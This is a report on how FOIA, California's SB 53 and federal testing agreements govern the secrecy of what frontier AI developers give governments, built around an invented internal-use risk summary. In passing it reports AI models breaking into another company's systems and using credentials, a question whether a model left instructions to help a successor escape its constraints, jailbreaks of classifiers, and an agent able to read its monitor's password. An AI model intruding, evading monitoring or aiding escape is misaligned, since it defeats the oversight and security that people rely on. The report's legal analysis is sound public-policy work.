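# Confidentiality guarantees and public-records exemptions for government access to AI developers

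## What do AI developers show governments, and what secrecy are they promised?

A confidentiality guarantee is a legal or contractual promise that limits who may see what an AI company gives a government. Officials want to examine models, test results and security arrangements that companies keep private. Companies hesitate to share them if a competitor or a newspaper can then request a copy from the government. Public-records laws, such as the US federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and the California Public Records Act (CPRA), let anyone request documents that a government body holds. A records exemption allows or requires an agency to refuse such requests for a class of documents.

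The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which has been in force since January 2026, defines them as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

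### Models at work before release

AI companies can use a model extensively in-house before releasing it to customers. Anthropic used its Mythos model widely in-house during the later stages of its development, and OpenAI's researchers used their coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Both examples come from *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), which collects companies' public statements about such use.

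*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organization that built it. Such a system is past development and already performs tasks and produces value. Charnock and colleagues prefer a wider definition that includes any model doing privileged work for the developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can also buy access to it. The wider definition seems better for oversight, because a publicly sold model may have permissions inside the company that customers never get.

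Regulators care about internal models because of what these models are permitted to do. Companies often run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, because researchers find refusals a nuisance. An internal model may also read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which a chatbot on a website can do.

Yet outsiders have almost no way to notice internal use. When a company releases a model, regulators can learn about it without the developer's help, from user complaints, outside research, press coverage and rivals' analysis. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals, so officials can't independently establish which systems exist, what they can do or what they are used for. A legal power to demand documents doesn't fully solve this. Kwon and Casper give the example of a bill introduced in Congress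 in September 2025, which would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Officials would first have to know which company to ask, and they may not know that when a system is only used internally.

### How officials get in

Government access means any route by which officials see a developer's non-public models, documents, staff or premises. The routes differ a good deal in what the government ends up holding.

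The simplest form of government access is the mandatory filing. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Frontier developers must also report any critical safety incident, which the law defines as one of four kinds of serious event, within 15 days of discovering it. In both cases, Cal OES receives the company's own account. Kwon and Casper stress that the underlying test data, methods and raw incident logs stay with the developer, and that the law provides no independent way to check the summary against them. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty for large developers of up to $1 million per violation, but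 this probably deters outright lies more than vagueness.

Voluntary testing before release gives officials access to the model itself. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, does most of this testing. (The federal government has since replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*), and NIST's page for the body is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.) CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind,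 Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

The material developers share is far more sensitive than a written summary. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do without them. Evaluators from across the government may take part, so a developer that agrees to CAISI testing may be showing its model to more than one agency. Some testing can happen in classified settings.

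Companies can also let an evaluator examine their defences, on site or through their systems. The usual comparison is nuclear regulation, where inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at the plants and see monitoring data as it comes in. Kwon and Casper found nothing equivalent for internal AI systems in the California and New York laws, but some companies have given access voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests and answers. Government testers found ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", and the companies used these findings to strengthen the filters. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR later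 got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single comparative report. These reviews probably gave outsiders the deepest access they have had. But METR isn't part of a government, so officials learn what it found only if METR or the companies tell them.

Governments can also compel disclosure by subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testimony. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The following month the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection law. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, it contains sixteen requests over 17 pages. The requests extend well beyond the Hugging Face break-in. One covers unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model into any computer, and another covers every incident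 in which a model found or used credentials on a public service. The most prominent demand was for the names of employees who had raised safety concerns. California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

A letter from a legislator looks similar to a subpoena but has much less force. A company that ignores such letters suffers politically, perhaps badly, while one that ignores a subpoena can end up in front of a judge. In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, due by the 24th, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that only the Speaker, Mike Johnson, could get AI chief executives to testify under oath. Senators of both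 parties sent their own demands in September (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

### Three promises under one word

"Confidential" can refer to at least three different promises, and a developer that holds one of them doesn't thereby hold the others.

A records exemption limits what the public can demand from an agency. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and certain employee reports from the California Public Records Act (CPRA), so a journalist has no right under that act to get a developer's summary from Cal OES. The exemption clause itself doesn't forbid officials to discuss these documents or send them to another agency. It also doesn't stop the developer from publishing its own filing.

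Handling limits restrict what officials can do with the material they hold. Cal OES must restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and guard them against unauthorized access. The California Legislature let Cal OES pass incident reports to lawmakers, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, provided it first strongly considers the risks to trade secrets and security. Rules like these protect a company from careless circulation inside government, which a records exemption doesn't cover. But a need-to-know rule only governs staff access, so without an exemption the agency would still need a legal ground to refuse a public-records request.

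Nondisclosure terms are contract clauses that bind the parties who sign them. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, relies on such terms. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners, subject to "appropriate" confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. A contract can be far more exact than a statute. It can name the people who may see a model, limit what they may use it for and set a date for returning it. But it doesn't bind a court, a congressional committee or a newspaper that hasn't signed it, and the parties can't agree to cancel a right that a statute gives to someone else.

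These promises leave gaps when a second government seeks the same document. Suppose a developer files a risk summary with California, and Alabama then subpoenas the company's own copy. California's exemption applies to records requests under a California act, and the need-to-know rule applies to the staff of a California office, so neither binds Alabama's attorney general. If the developer has to hand over its copy, the document's secrecy then depends on Alabama law and whatever terms the company's lawyers can negotiate.

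### Why the developer's consent still counts

Where access is voluntary, developers have leverage because they can decline. Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or pre-release clearance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that the President pulled an earlier draft in May over concerns that included a longer review window. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised clients to carefully evaluate the scheme's implications for intellectual property, competition and information-sharing before taking part. A general counsel who reads that advice will want to see the nondisclosure terms first. However, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) also warned that companies could come to feel they have to take part in the review windows and the tier of "trusted partners".

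Developers' consent matters even when a filing is compulsory, partly because legislators must first pass the law that requires it. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required annual audits by independent assessors, incident reports within 72 hours, and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, has no audit requirement, allows 15 days for most incident reports and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It is hard to establish how much of this narrowing was due to developers. Critics had attacked the earlier bill's shutdown requirement as technically infeasible and as a barrier to open-source development, and Newsom had asked for an approach based more firmly on evidence. Still, the episode shows that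 opponents of a mandatory bill can win large concessions before it becomes law, and a promise of secrecy is one of the easier concessions for a legislator to offer.

What governments see also depends on the developer, which chooses which assessments to run and writes the summary of them. A reluctant company can comply with a page of accurate generalities, and an official who has never seen the underlying data will struggle to identify what is missing. Supporters of secrecy argue that companies write more frankly when they know the filing will stay confidential. That may well be true, but it needs separate evidence.

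### A sample summary

It helps to have a particular document in mind. The following internal-use risk summary is invented, as is the company that files it. Call it the sample summary. It has three entries:

- (a) **Training method.** The model learned to carry out long research tasks by practising on problems that an earlier model wrote and graded. The entry explains how the company kept the grading honest.
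- (b) **Unfixed security weakness.** An AI agent with access to the company's build system can read the password of the service that monitors it. Engineers have not yet closed the hole.
- (c) **Monitoring result.** Testers had the model attempt harmful actions inside the company's own systems. The monitoring missed 14% of them.

The case for secrecy differs for each entry. Entry (a) is worth money to a competitor, and may be for years. Entry (b) would help a thief or a misbehaving model, but only until the engineers fix the fault. Entry (c) contains no recipe, and an attacker would learn little from it except that the monitoring is imperfect. Publishing it would mostly hurt the company's reputation. Charnock and colleagues describe much the same three worries among developers, about proprietary workflows, exposed vulnerabilities and bad publicity. They suggest that publishing high-level summaries,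 and sharing the sensitive detail privately with regulators and trusted outsiders, could address most of these worries. They also concede that no such arrangement can stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate.

A guarantee that covers the whole document keeps all three entries from the public, including entry (c), from which an outsider could learn most about whether the oversight works. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom commissioned around the time of the SB 1047 veto, urged the state to "trust but verify". A closed filing lets an official try to verify what the company has done, but nobody else can check what the official does in response. If someone at the state office reads that the monitoring missed 14% of harmful actions, the public can't tell whether that person called the company the same afternoon or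 did nothing.

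## Could a journalist get a developer's submission under federal records law?

FOIA covers only records that federal agencies hold. Under SB 53, risk summaries go to a California office, and courts have held that FOIA doesn't apply to state governments. A journalist using FOIA therefore needs a federal agency to have a copy of the sample summary. If the company also gave one to CAISI voluntarily, as part of a testing agreement, CAISI would very probably send the journalist a page with entries (a) and (b) blacked out. Entry (c), the monitoring result, is the one worth disputing, and the law on it is unsettled.

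### Filing the request

Under the U.S. Code, a request only has to describe the records reasonably and follow the agency's published rules. The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, and can take 10 more in unusual circumstances. Journalists pay for copying but not for the search. They can ask for faster handling if they show an urgent need to inform the public about something the federal government has done or allegedly done. A request about how CAISI reacted to the 14% figure would fit that rule better than a request about the company. Releasing a record to one person comes close to releasing it to everyone, because the agency must post a released record online once people have requested it three times, or if it expects more requests for it.

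The summary must also be an "agency record", meaning that CAISI controls it. *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, a legal overview for Congress (Barczewski 2024), lists four factors that the D.C. Circuit (the federal appeals court in Washington) considers: whether the document's creator meant to keep control of it, whether the agency can freely use and dispose of it, how far agency staff have read or relied on it, and how far it has become part of the agency's files. A summary that the company emailed to CAISI, and that CAISI filed, easily qualifies. One that testers read on a company laptop and then handed back probably doesn't. FOIA also wouldn't cover a copy held only by the National Security Council, because courts don't count the council as an agency under the law.

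Requests take much longer than the deadlines allow. In July 2023 the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, asked a branch of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) for papers that Tyson Foods had filed to get a climate-friendly label for a brand of beef. According to the ruling, reproduced in LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), the agency released 106 pages with redactions and failed to answer an appeal on time. It found about 215 more pages after the group sued, and another 58 after both sides had finished their written arguments. Judge Amit Mehta decided the case in August 2026, more than three years after the request.

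### The company objects

Executive Order 12600, issued in 1987, would normally require CAISI to notify a company before releasing its confidential commercial information. The company can object, and if CAISI overrules the objection, it must explain why. The order defines this as information whose release could cause "substantial competitive harm", a test the Supreme Court has since discarded. According to Barczewski, the Justice Department has told agencies to use the broader modern definition when deciding whom to notify.

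Whether an agency releases a company's records can depend heavily on whether the company objects. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a news organisation, asked the Department of Labor for reports in which federal contractors described the make-up of their workforces. The department released the reports of every contractor that didn't object and withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 contractors that did, according to the appeals court opinion in the case that followed, *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (Johnstone, 2025). The company in our example would surely object to the release of all three entries.

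### The training method

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person and that is privileged or confidential. ("Person" includes companies.)

The term "trade secret" has a narrower meaning under FOIA than in ordinary trade-secret law. Since 1983 the D.C. Circuit has limited it to a "secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that is used to make goods for trade and results from innovation or substantial effort. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4*, a guide to the case law, adds that the secret must relate directly to the process of production. Courts have therefore treated the way a company makes a drug as a trade secret, but not data on how airbags perform.

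Entry (a), the training method, is about as close to a production process as software gets. In the Tyson case, Judge Mehta accepted much weaker examples, including a table of the points in beef production where suppliers could cut emissions and the method for counting those emissions. The Environmental Working Group argued that both merely assessed the beef's effect on the climate. Mehta held that they were part of how Tyson made the product, because the company couldn't sell the labelled beef without them.

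It probably wouldn't help the journalist to argue that a model used only in-house isn't a good for trade. The same method would presumably work for models the company sells, and even if it didn't, entry (a) would still count as confidential commercial information. CAISI would withhold it, and a court would almost certainly agree.

### What "confidential" means

Entries (b) and (c) report a fault and a test result. Neither describes how to make anything, so CAISI would have to show that they are commercial and confidential. Courts have used three main tests for "confidential" since 1974.

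In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if disclosing it would probably either make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or substantially harm the submitter's competitive position. An agency would have had difficulty using competitive harm to justify withholding a figure that embarrassed a company but was no use to its rivals.

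*Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) concerned safety reports that a nuclear industry body had voluntarily given the regulator. The D.C. Circuit kept the *National Parks* test for information that companies must submit. It held that voluntary submissions are confidential if the submitter wouldn't customarily release such information to the public, so the agency no longer had to predict harm from disclosing them. Few other appeals courts adopted the distinction.

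The Supreme Court replaced the *National Parks* test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A reporter looking into food-stamp fraud had asked the USDA how much each shop received from the programme. The lower courts ordered disclosure because they found it wouldn't do the shops substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed because "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress passed FOIA in 1966. It held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

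The owner must in every case have kept the information private, but the words "at least" leave open whether the government must also have promised secrecy. The Court didn't decide that question because the USDA had long made such a promise in its regulations. It also didn't explain what form a promise has to take.

This gap matters less for CAISI than one might expect, because trial judges in Washington treat *Critical Mass* as still binding for voluntary submissions and so don't require a promise of confidentiality. Mehta took the same view in the Tyson case, where nobody had shown that the agency made any promise. The question would become important if Congress made risk summaries compulsory and neither the law nor the agency addressed confidentiality.

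Under federal law, entries (b) and (c) are probably both confidential. The best evidence against this would be that the company had published monitoring results for its earlier models, because it would then struggle to show that it customarily keeps such figures private.

### What "commercial" means

Requesters now dispute whether information is "commercial", because it has become so easy to show that it is confidential. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked the Bureau of Prisons for records about its purchases of pentobarbital, the drug it used in executions. The bureau withheld the suppliers' names, and a trial judge agreed that the names were commercial because the suppliers could lose business if exposed. In *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2023), the D.C. Circuit rejected that reasoning. It held that the information must "in and of itself"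 concern the exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit, so the prospect of bad publicity isn't enough.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, raised the same objection to withholding the workforce reports. The Department of Labor argued that a security firm's headcount determines how many hours of guarding it can sell. Johnstone replied that wages, schedules and overheads matter too, and that the reports contained none of these. The court found the link to the firm's sales too indirect and ordered the reports released in July 2025. Both rulings depended on the meaning of "commercial" and did not decide what harm an agency must show.

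A 14% miss rate may or may not count as commercial information. In *CREW*, the D.C. Circuit gave examples of information that courts had rightly treated as commercial, including safety data on medical devices and the nuclear safety reports from *Critical Mass*. If customers can buy the monitored model, entry (c) looks much like product safety data. If the company uses the model only in-house, entry (c) looks more like a report on how well the company polices its own operations. Courts have disagreed about whether such reports are commercial. A Washington judge held in 2018 that information about how a company ran its compliance programme was commercial, as the Department of Justice notes. A New York judge held in 2021 that such information, including a company's internal analysis of misconduct, was not.

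### The foreseeable-harm rule

An agency may have to release information even if it falls within an exemption. Since 2016 FOIA has let agencies withhold information only if they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Department of Justice had already adopted a similar standard in 1993 as a policy for deciding which refusals it would defend in court. Congress wrote the standard into the statute because it was concerned that agencies were overusing the exemptions.

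The Supreme Court didn't mention the rule in *Argus Leader*, since the request in that case predated it. Trial judges then split over which interest Exemption 4 protects, as Varadarajan's *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* describes. A California judge held that the protected interest is confidentiality itself. On that view, every disclosure does harm, so the rule adds no further requirement. A Washington judge required harm to the submitter's economic or business interests.

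The first appeals court to decide the point agreed with the Washington judge. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a science writer wanted clinical study documents that the drug company Sarepta had submitted to win accelerated approval for a muscular dystrophy drug. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that an agency must show foreseeable harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests, though the harm need not be substantial. The writer still lost, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had explained in reasonably specific detail how release would hurt Sarepta. The court added that FOIA makes no exception when disclosure might serve public health.

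Mehta also required specific harm in the Tyson case and found it. Rivals could have used the withheld papers to copy Tyson's programme without paying for the research. Tyson had meanwhile settled a separate lawsuit by agreeing to restrict its climate claims for five years. But Mehta held that later events an agency couldn't anticipate don't undo its judgement, and in any case Tyson could still develop such a product.

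The USDA also argued that release would damage Tyson's reputation and discourage companies from giving the agency information. These harms matter more to AI companies. In a footnote, Mehta declined to decide whether such harms count.

### The weakness and the miss rate

Releasing entry (b), the exposed password, could help a thief steal the model, which would be a severe financial loss. Under *CREW*, however, harmful consequences don't make information commercial, and it isn't obvious that a badly stored password concerns the sale of anything. CAISI would answer that the flaw is in the system the company uses to build its product. A court would probably accept this, if only to avoid releasing the password. Still, Exemption 4 is poorly suited to protecting information about security flaws, and the agency's lawyers would look for another ground as well. They might have one if the company had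 submitted the weakness under the federal statute on sharing cyber-threat information.

Given Mehta's reasoning about later events, a journalist who learns that engineers have fixed the fault would do better to file a new request than to rely on the fix in a lawsuit over the earlier refusal.

Disclosing entry (c) would mainly risk the company's reputation, and after *CREW* a court could well hold that Exemption 4 doesn't protect against that. But *CREW* defined "commercial", and *Seife* requires only some commercial or financial harm, so the agency could argue that losing customers to bad publicity qualifies. It could also argue that developers will stop volunteering for tests if the press publishes their miss rates.

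The journalist's odds would depend partly on where they sue. FOIA allows a suit in Washington, in the district where the records are, or in the district where the requester lives or has a principal place of business. A reporter based in California could rely on the workforce ruling to argue that entry (c) isn't commercial. In Washington, where *Critical Mass* treated voluntary safety reports as both commercial and confidential, the journalist's chances look somewhat worse than even.

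CAISI can't withhold (c) merely because it is on the same page as (a). FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and normally to mark how much they deleted and under which exemption. California's exemption for SB 53 filings, by contrast, covers whole documents.

Exemption 4 only covers information "obtained from a person", so it may not cover the results of CAISI's own tests. It can apply when officials summarise what a company told them, or write down what they learn on an inspection. In one case it covered government inspectors' notes on the colour, size and sugar content of a company's raisins. In an older case, though, government staff tested hearing aids with their own equipment and expertise, and a court held that the results had not been obtained from a person. If CAISI ran its own attacks on the company's monitoring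 and recorded a miss rate, the journalist would cite the hearing-aid case, while the company would cite the one about raisins. CAISI might also rely on Exemption 5, which protects certain internal government memoranda, including staff deliberations.

### Appeal and lawsuit

If CAISI refuses, the journalist has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, who has 20 working days to decide. The journalist can also use a federal mediation office. If the agency misses its deadlines, the journalist can go straight to court.

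The formal rules in court favor the journalist. The judge considers the agency's refusal afresh, the agency must justify it, and the judge can read the disputed pages in private. A requester who substantially prevails can recover legal fees.

Judges decide most of these cases on written statements. The judge presumes that an agency's sworn statements are made in good faith, and can rule for the agency on those alone if they are specific and nothing in the record contradicts them. The journalist has to argue without having read the withheld page. In the Tyson case, the decisive statements came from a senior vice president of Tyson, who explained in a second affidavit how competitors could use each document. In *CREW*, the Bureau of Prisons had offered no statements from its suppliers. A developer that wants entry (c) to stay secret should therefore expect to help the agency's lawyers and to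 describe a loss more concrete than embarrassment.

The Environmental Working Group eventually read the Tyson papers through a separate consumer-protection lawsuit against the company. But it received them under a court's protective order and no longer had them when Mehta held a hearing in July 2026.

### Classified material and other secrecy laws

Two other exemptions could cover parts of a developer's submission. Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. It might apply to entry (b) if the monitored model had, say, serious cyber-attack abilities, or to tests that CAISI ran in a classified setting. The information must meet the criteria for classification, not just be marked "secret".

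Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion or set particular criteria for withholding, and if Congress passed it after October 2009, it must cite Exemption 3. A promise in an executive order or a contract isn't a statute, so the confidentiality terms under Executive Order 14409 don't qualify by themselves. Some existing statutes cover work close to CAISI's. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists one on joint research agreements with companies and another that lets NIST, CAISI's parent body, withhold information from its investigations of building failures if release might endanger public safety. Where Exemption 3 applies, the agency doesn't have to show foreseeable harm.

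### When the agency wants to publish

Suppose CAISI's director reads entry (c) and thinks the public should know about it. FOIA wouldn't prevent the director from disclosing it, because its exemptions allow agencies to withhold information but don't require them to. The Trade Secrets Act might, because it makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose almost any confidential business information, not just trade secrets, unless a law authorises the disclosure. Offenders can be imprisoned for up to a year and must lose their jobs. According to the Department of Justice, nearly every court to consider the question has held that the act covers the same information as Exemption 4. Agencies therefore have something close to a duty to withhold business information that falls under that exemption.

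This may also undermine the foreseeable-harm rule. An agency can skip the harm test if a law prohibits disclosure. If the Trade Secrets Act prohibits disclosure of everything within Exemption 4, an agency would never have to show harm to a company. Johnstone expressly left the question open. The argument seems doubtful because it would make the 2016 rule pointless for Exemption 4, and the Second Circuit rejected another reading in *Seife* for a similar reason. But if other appeals courts accept the argument, the journalist would lose the best argument for entry (c) and could dispute only the meaning of "commercial".

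The company can also sue to prevent release. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop a federal agency from releasing reports about the carmaker's workforce. The Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue directly under FOIA or the Trade Secrets Act, but can challenge the agency's decision to disclose under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. The company can argue in that challenge that disclosure would violate the Trade Secrets Act and is therefore unlawful. In these "reverse-FOIA" suits, the company bears the burden of proof, and the judge defers more to the agency than in a requester's suit.

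Breaking a promise of secrecy can also cost the government money. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use and disclose its health, safety and environmental data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, which forbids the government to take property without just compensation. The result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

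- Before October 1972 the statute promised nothing, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy and disclosure took nothing from it.
- From then until September 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company had marked as trade secrets. Disclosing those data could be a taking.
- After that the statute told companies in advance how the agency could use and disclose their data. A company that submitted data anyway had accepted those terms.

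The Court also held that the Trade Secrets Act isn't by itself a promise of confidentiality. The remedy for a taking was compensation, so Monsanto couldn't use a takings claim to block disclosure.

An express written promise therefore protects an AI company better than a general expectation of discretion. If CAISI promised to keep the sample summary secret and then published the training method, the company would have a serious claim for compensation. Its claim over the 14% figure would be weaker but still arguable, because Monsanto's data also concerned safety. An agency that wants to publish miss rates would face much less legal risk if it said so before collecting them.

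### Does the exemption protect too much?

Varadarajan argues that *Argus Leader* made it easier for firms to hide damaging information, because the test defers too much to their habits of secrecy. A company that keeps everything private already meets most of it. Those denied records are often journalists and watchdog groups checking on the regulator as much as on the firm. Varadarajan's examples include the documents Boeing gave the Federal Aviation Administration to get the 737 Max flying again after two fatal crashes, and records of worker injuries at Amazon warehouses.

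Companies that submit information can reasonably answer that the Supreme Court described FOIA as a balance between disclosure and other interests, including assurances that encourage companies to cooperate with federal programmes and share vital information. Under the old test, companies also had to guess, before handing anything over, whether a judge would later find the harm from its release substantial. Even Justice Breyer, who dissented in part, had reservations about how heavy the burden of showing substantial harm was, and would have asked instead for genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. Varadarajan accepts that firms have legitimate reasons to keep valuable information from competitors.

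Both sides should agree about entry (a). For entry (c), the company has to rely on the claim that developers will share less if their results become public. If true, that is a good reason for secrecy, but *Argus Leader* lets an agency treat information as confidential without any evidence for the claim. This seems to be the strongest part of Varadarajan's criticism.

Varadarajan would have the courts repair the damage by enforcing the requirement that information be "commercial" and by requiring a showing of harm. Requesters have so far had more success disputing whether information is commercial than disputing harm. They won the workforce reports and made the Bureau of Prisons defend its withholding again on the first argument, while the requesters in *Seife* and the Tyson case both lost on the second. Senators of both parties introduced a bill in 2019 to restore the old competitive-harm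 test, but it did not pass.

### What Congress can demand

By its own terms, FOIA "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". CAISI could therefore black out entry (c) for a journalist but could not use FOIA to justify blacking it out for a Senate committee. The executive branch might still claim executive privilege or rely on some other law.

The Justice Department has long maintained that "Congress" means either chamber as a whole, its committees and subcommittees, and their chairs. Under this reading, other members get no special access, even for official work. In 2017 the department wrote that the executive branch's general policy was to give them only what the public could get. After Senator Charles Grassley objected, a 2019 opinion softened the tone by stating that agencies should give members' requests "due weight and sympathetic consideration", and often provide more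 than FOIA requires. But the department still regards answering as discretionary, and an agency can refuse if it needs to protect confidential information.

The D.C. Circuit took a broader view in *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979). The Army had given an internal memorandum to a congressman, and a requester argued that it could no longer withhold the document from the public. The court disagreed, reasoning that the special rule covers any member acting in an official capacity, because every member votes on laws and may need information to do so. The Justice Department says this reasoning wasn't essential to the decision and doesn't bind the department. Barczewski reports that later decisions in Washington appear to treat it as binding.

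Under *Murphy*, CAISI can show a legislator the whole summary in confidence without losing its right to withhold it from the journalist. The journalist can't use FOIA to get the summary from the legislator's office either, because FOIA doesn't apply to Congress.

None of the House Democrats who questioned OpenAI in August 2026 chaired a committee. If they had asked CAISI for the sample summary instead, the agency could have followed the Justice Department's view and sent them the same redacted page as the journalist. If a committee chair had asked, CAISI couldn't have used Exemption 4 to withhold any of the three entries.

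## What do federal agreements with developers keep secret?

A developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model relies on both FOIA's exemptions and a signed agreement with CAISI. None of CAISI's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI appears to be public. Outsiders know about the terms only from press releases and a few remarks by officials.

### The testing agreements

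In 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. They also planned joint research with the institute on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute intended to work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements to the companies, so a second government may see some of what the companies share. The announcement doesn't explain what limits apply to such sharing.

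The renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also seem to be memoranda of understanding (MOUs). A spokesperson said in May 2026 that the partnerships "reflect updated MOUs" (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST calls the three newer arrangements simply "agreements".

A memorandum of understanding usually isn't a binding contract, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the two 2024 agreements as not legally binding. If so, a company probably couldn't sue over a broken nondisclosure clause as it could under an ordinary contract, and would have to rely on general law. An official who leaked a training method would still risk prison under the Trade Secrets Act, and a written assurance might support a claim for compensation like Monsanto's. The company's most practical protection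 may be its ability to stop supplying models.

The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

### Would the law on joint research apply?

One federal statute could protect the testing much more firmly. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory can sign a cooperative research and development agreement with a company. The laboratory contributes staff, equipment or other resources, but no money, and the company contributes to the same specified research. The statute has separate rules for what the company brings and what the work produces:

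- The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company.
- The laboratory may protect results of the work for up to five years if they would have counted as such information had the company supplied them.

The statute qualifies under Exemption 3, so the agency would not have to show foreseeable harm. The five-year rule could also protect CAISI's own test results, which Exemption 4 may not cover. If CAISI's staff had measured the 14% miss rate themselves, the agency could withhold it for up to five years. It would still have to argue that the rate was commercial information, because the statute includes that requirement from Exemption 4.

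It is unclear whether the CAISI agreements qualify. They come close to the statute's definition in substance, since the company supplies a model and CAISI supplies testers. But neither of NIST's announcements uses the statutory term, and "memorandum of understanding" suggests a looser arrangement. A separate research agreement could exist alongside a memorandum, but a developer shouldn't count on the five-year protection unless its own agreement invokes the statute.

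### What CAISI publishes

CAISI's best-known published evaluations are of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI released one in September 2025 and another, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so CAISI could test them without an agreement and without promising DeepSeek confidentiality.

Findings about American partners have also reached the public through the companies. In September, NIST (2025) referred readers to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements that resulted from CAISI's work. This is a sensible way to handle something like entry (b), the exposed password, because the company can fix the fault before anyone reads about it. It works less well for entry (c), because the company decides what to publish. A post about improvements will naturally focus on problems the company has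 solved, so readers don't learn about the weaknesses it decided not to fix.

CAISI may since have been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports of such an order. In his U.S. Senate letter (2026), he asked them to release the research "to the extent possible" and argued that published findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. For the DeepSeek evaluations, at least, a promise to the developer couldn't be the reason for such an order, because DeepSeek had told CAISI nothing in confidence. The more likely reason is that the government wants to keep secret what it knows about models' capabilities.

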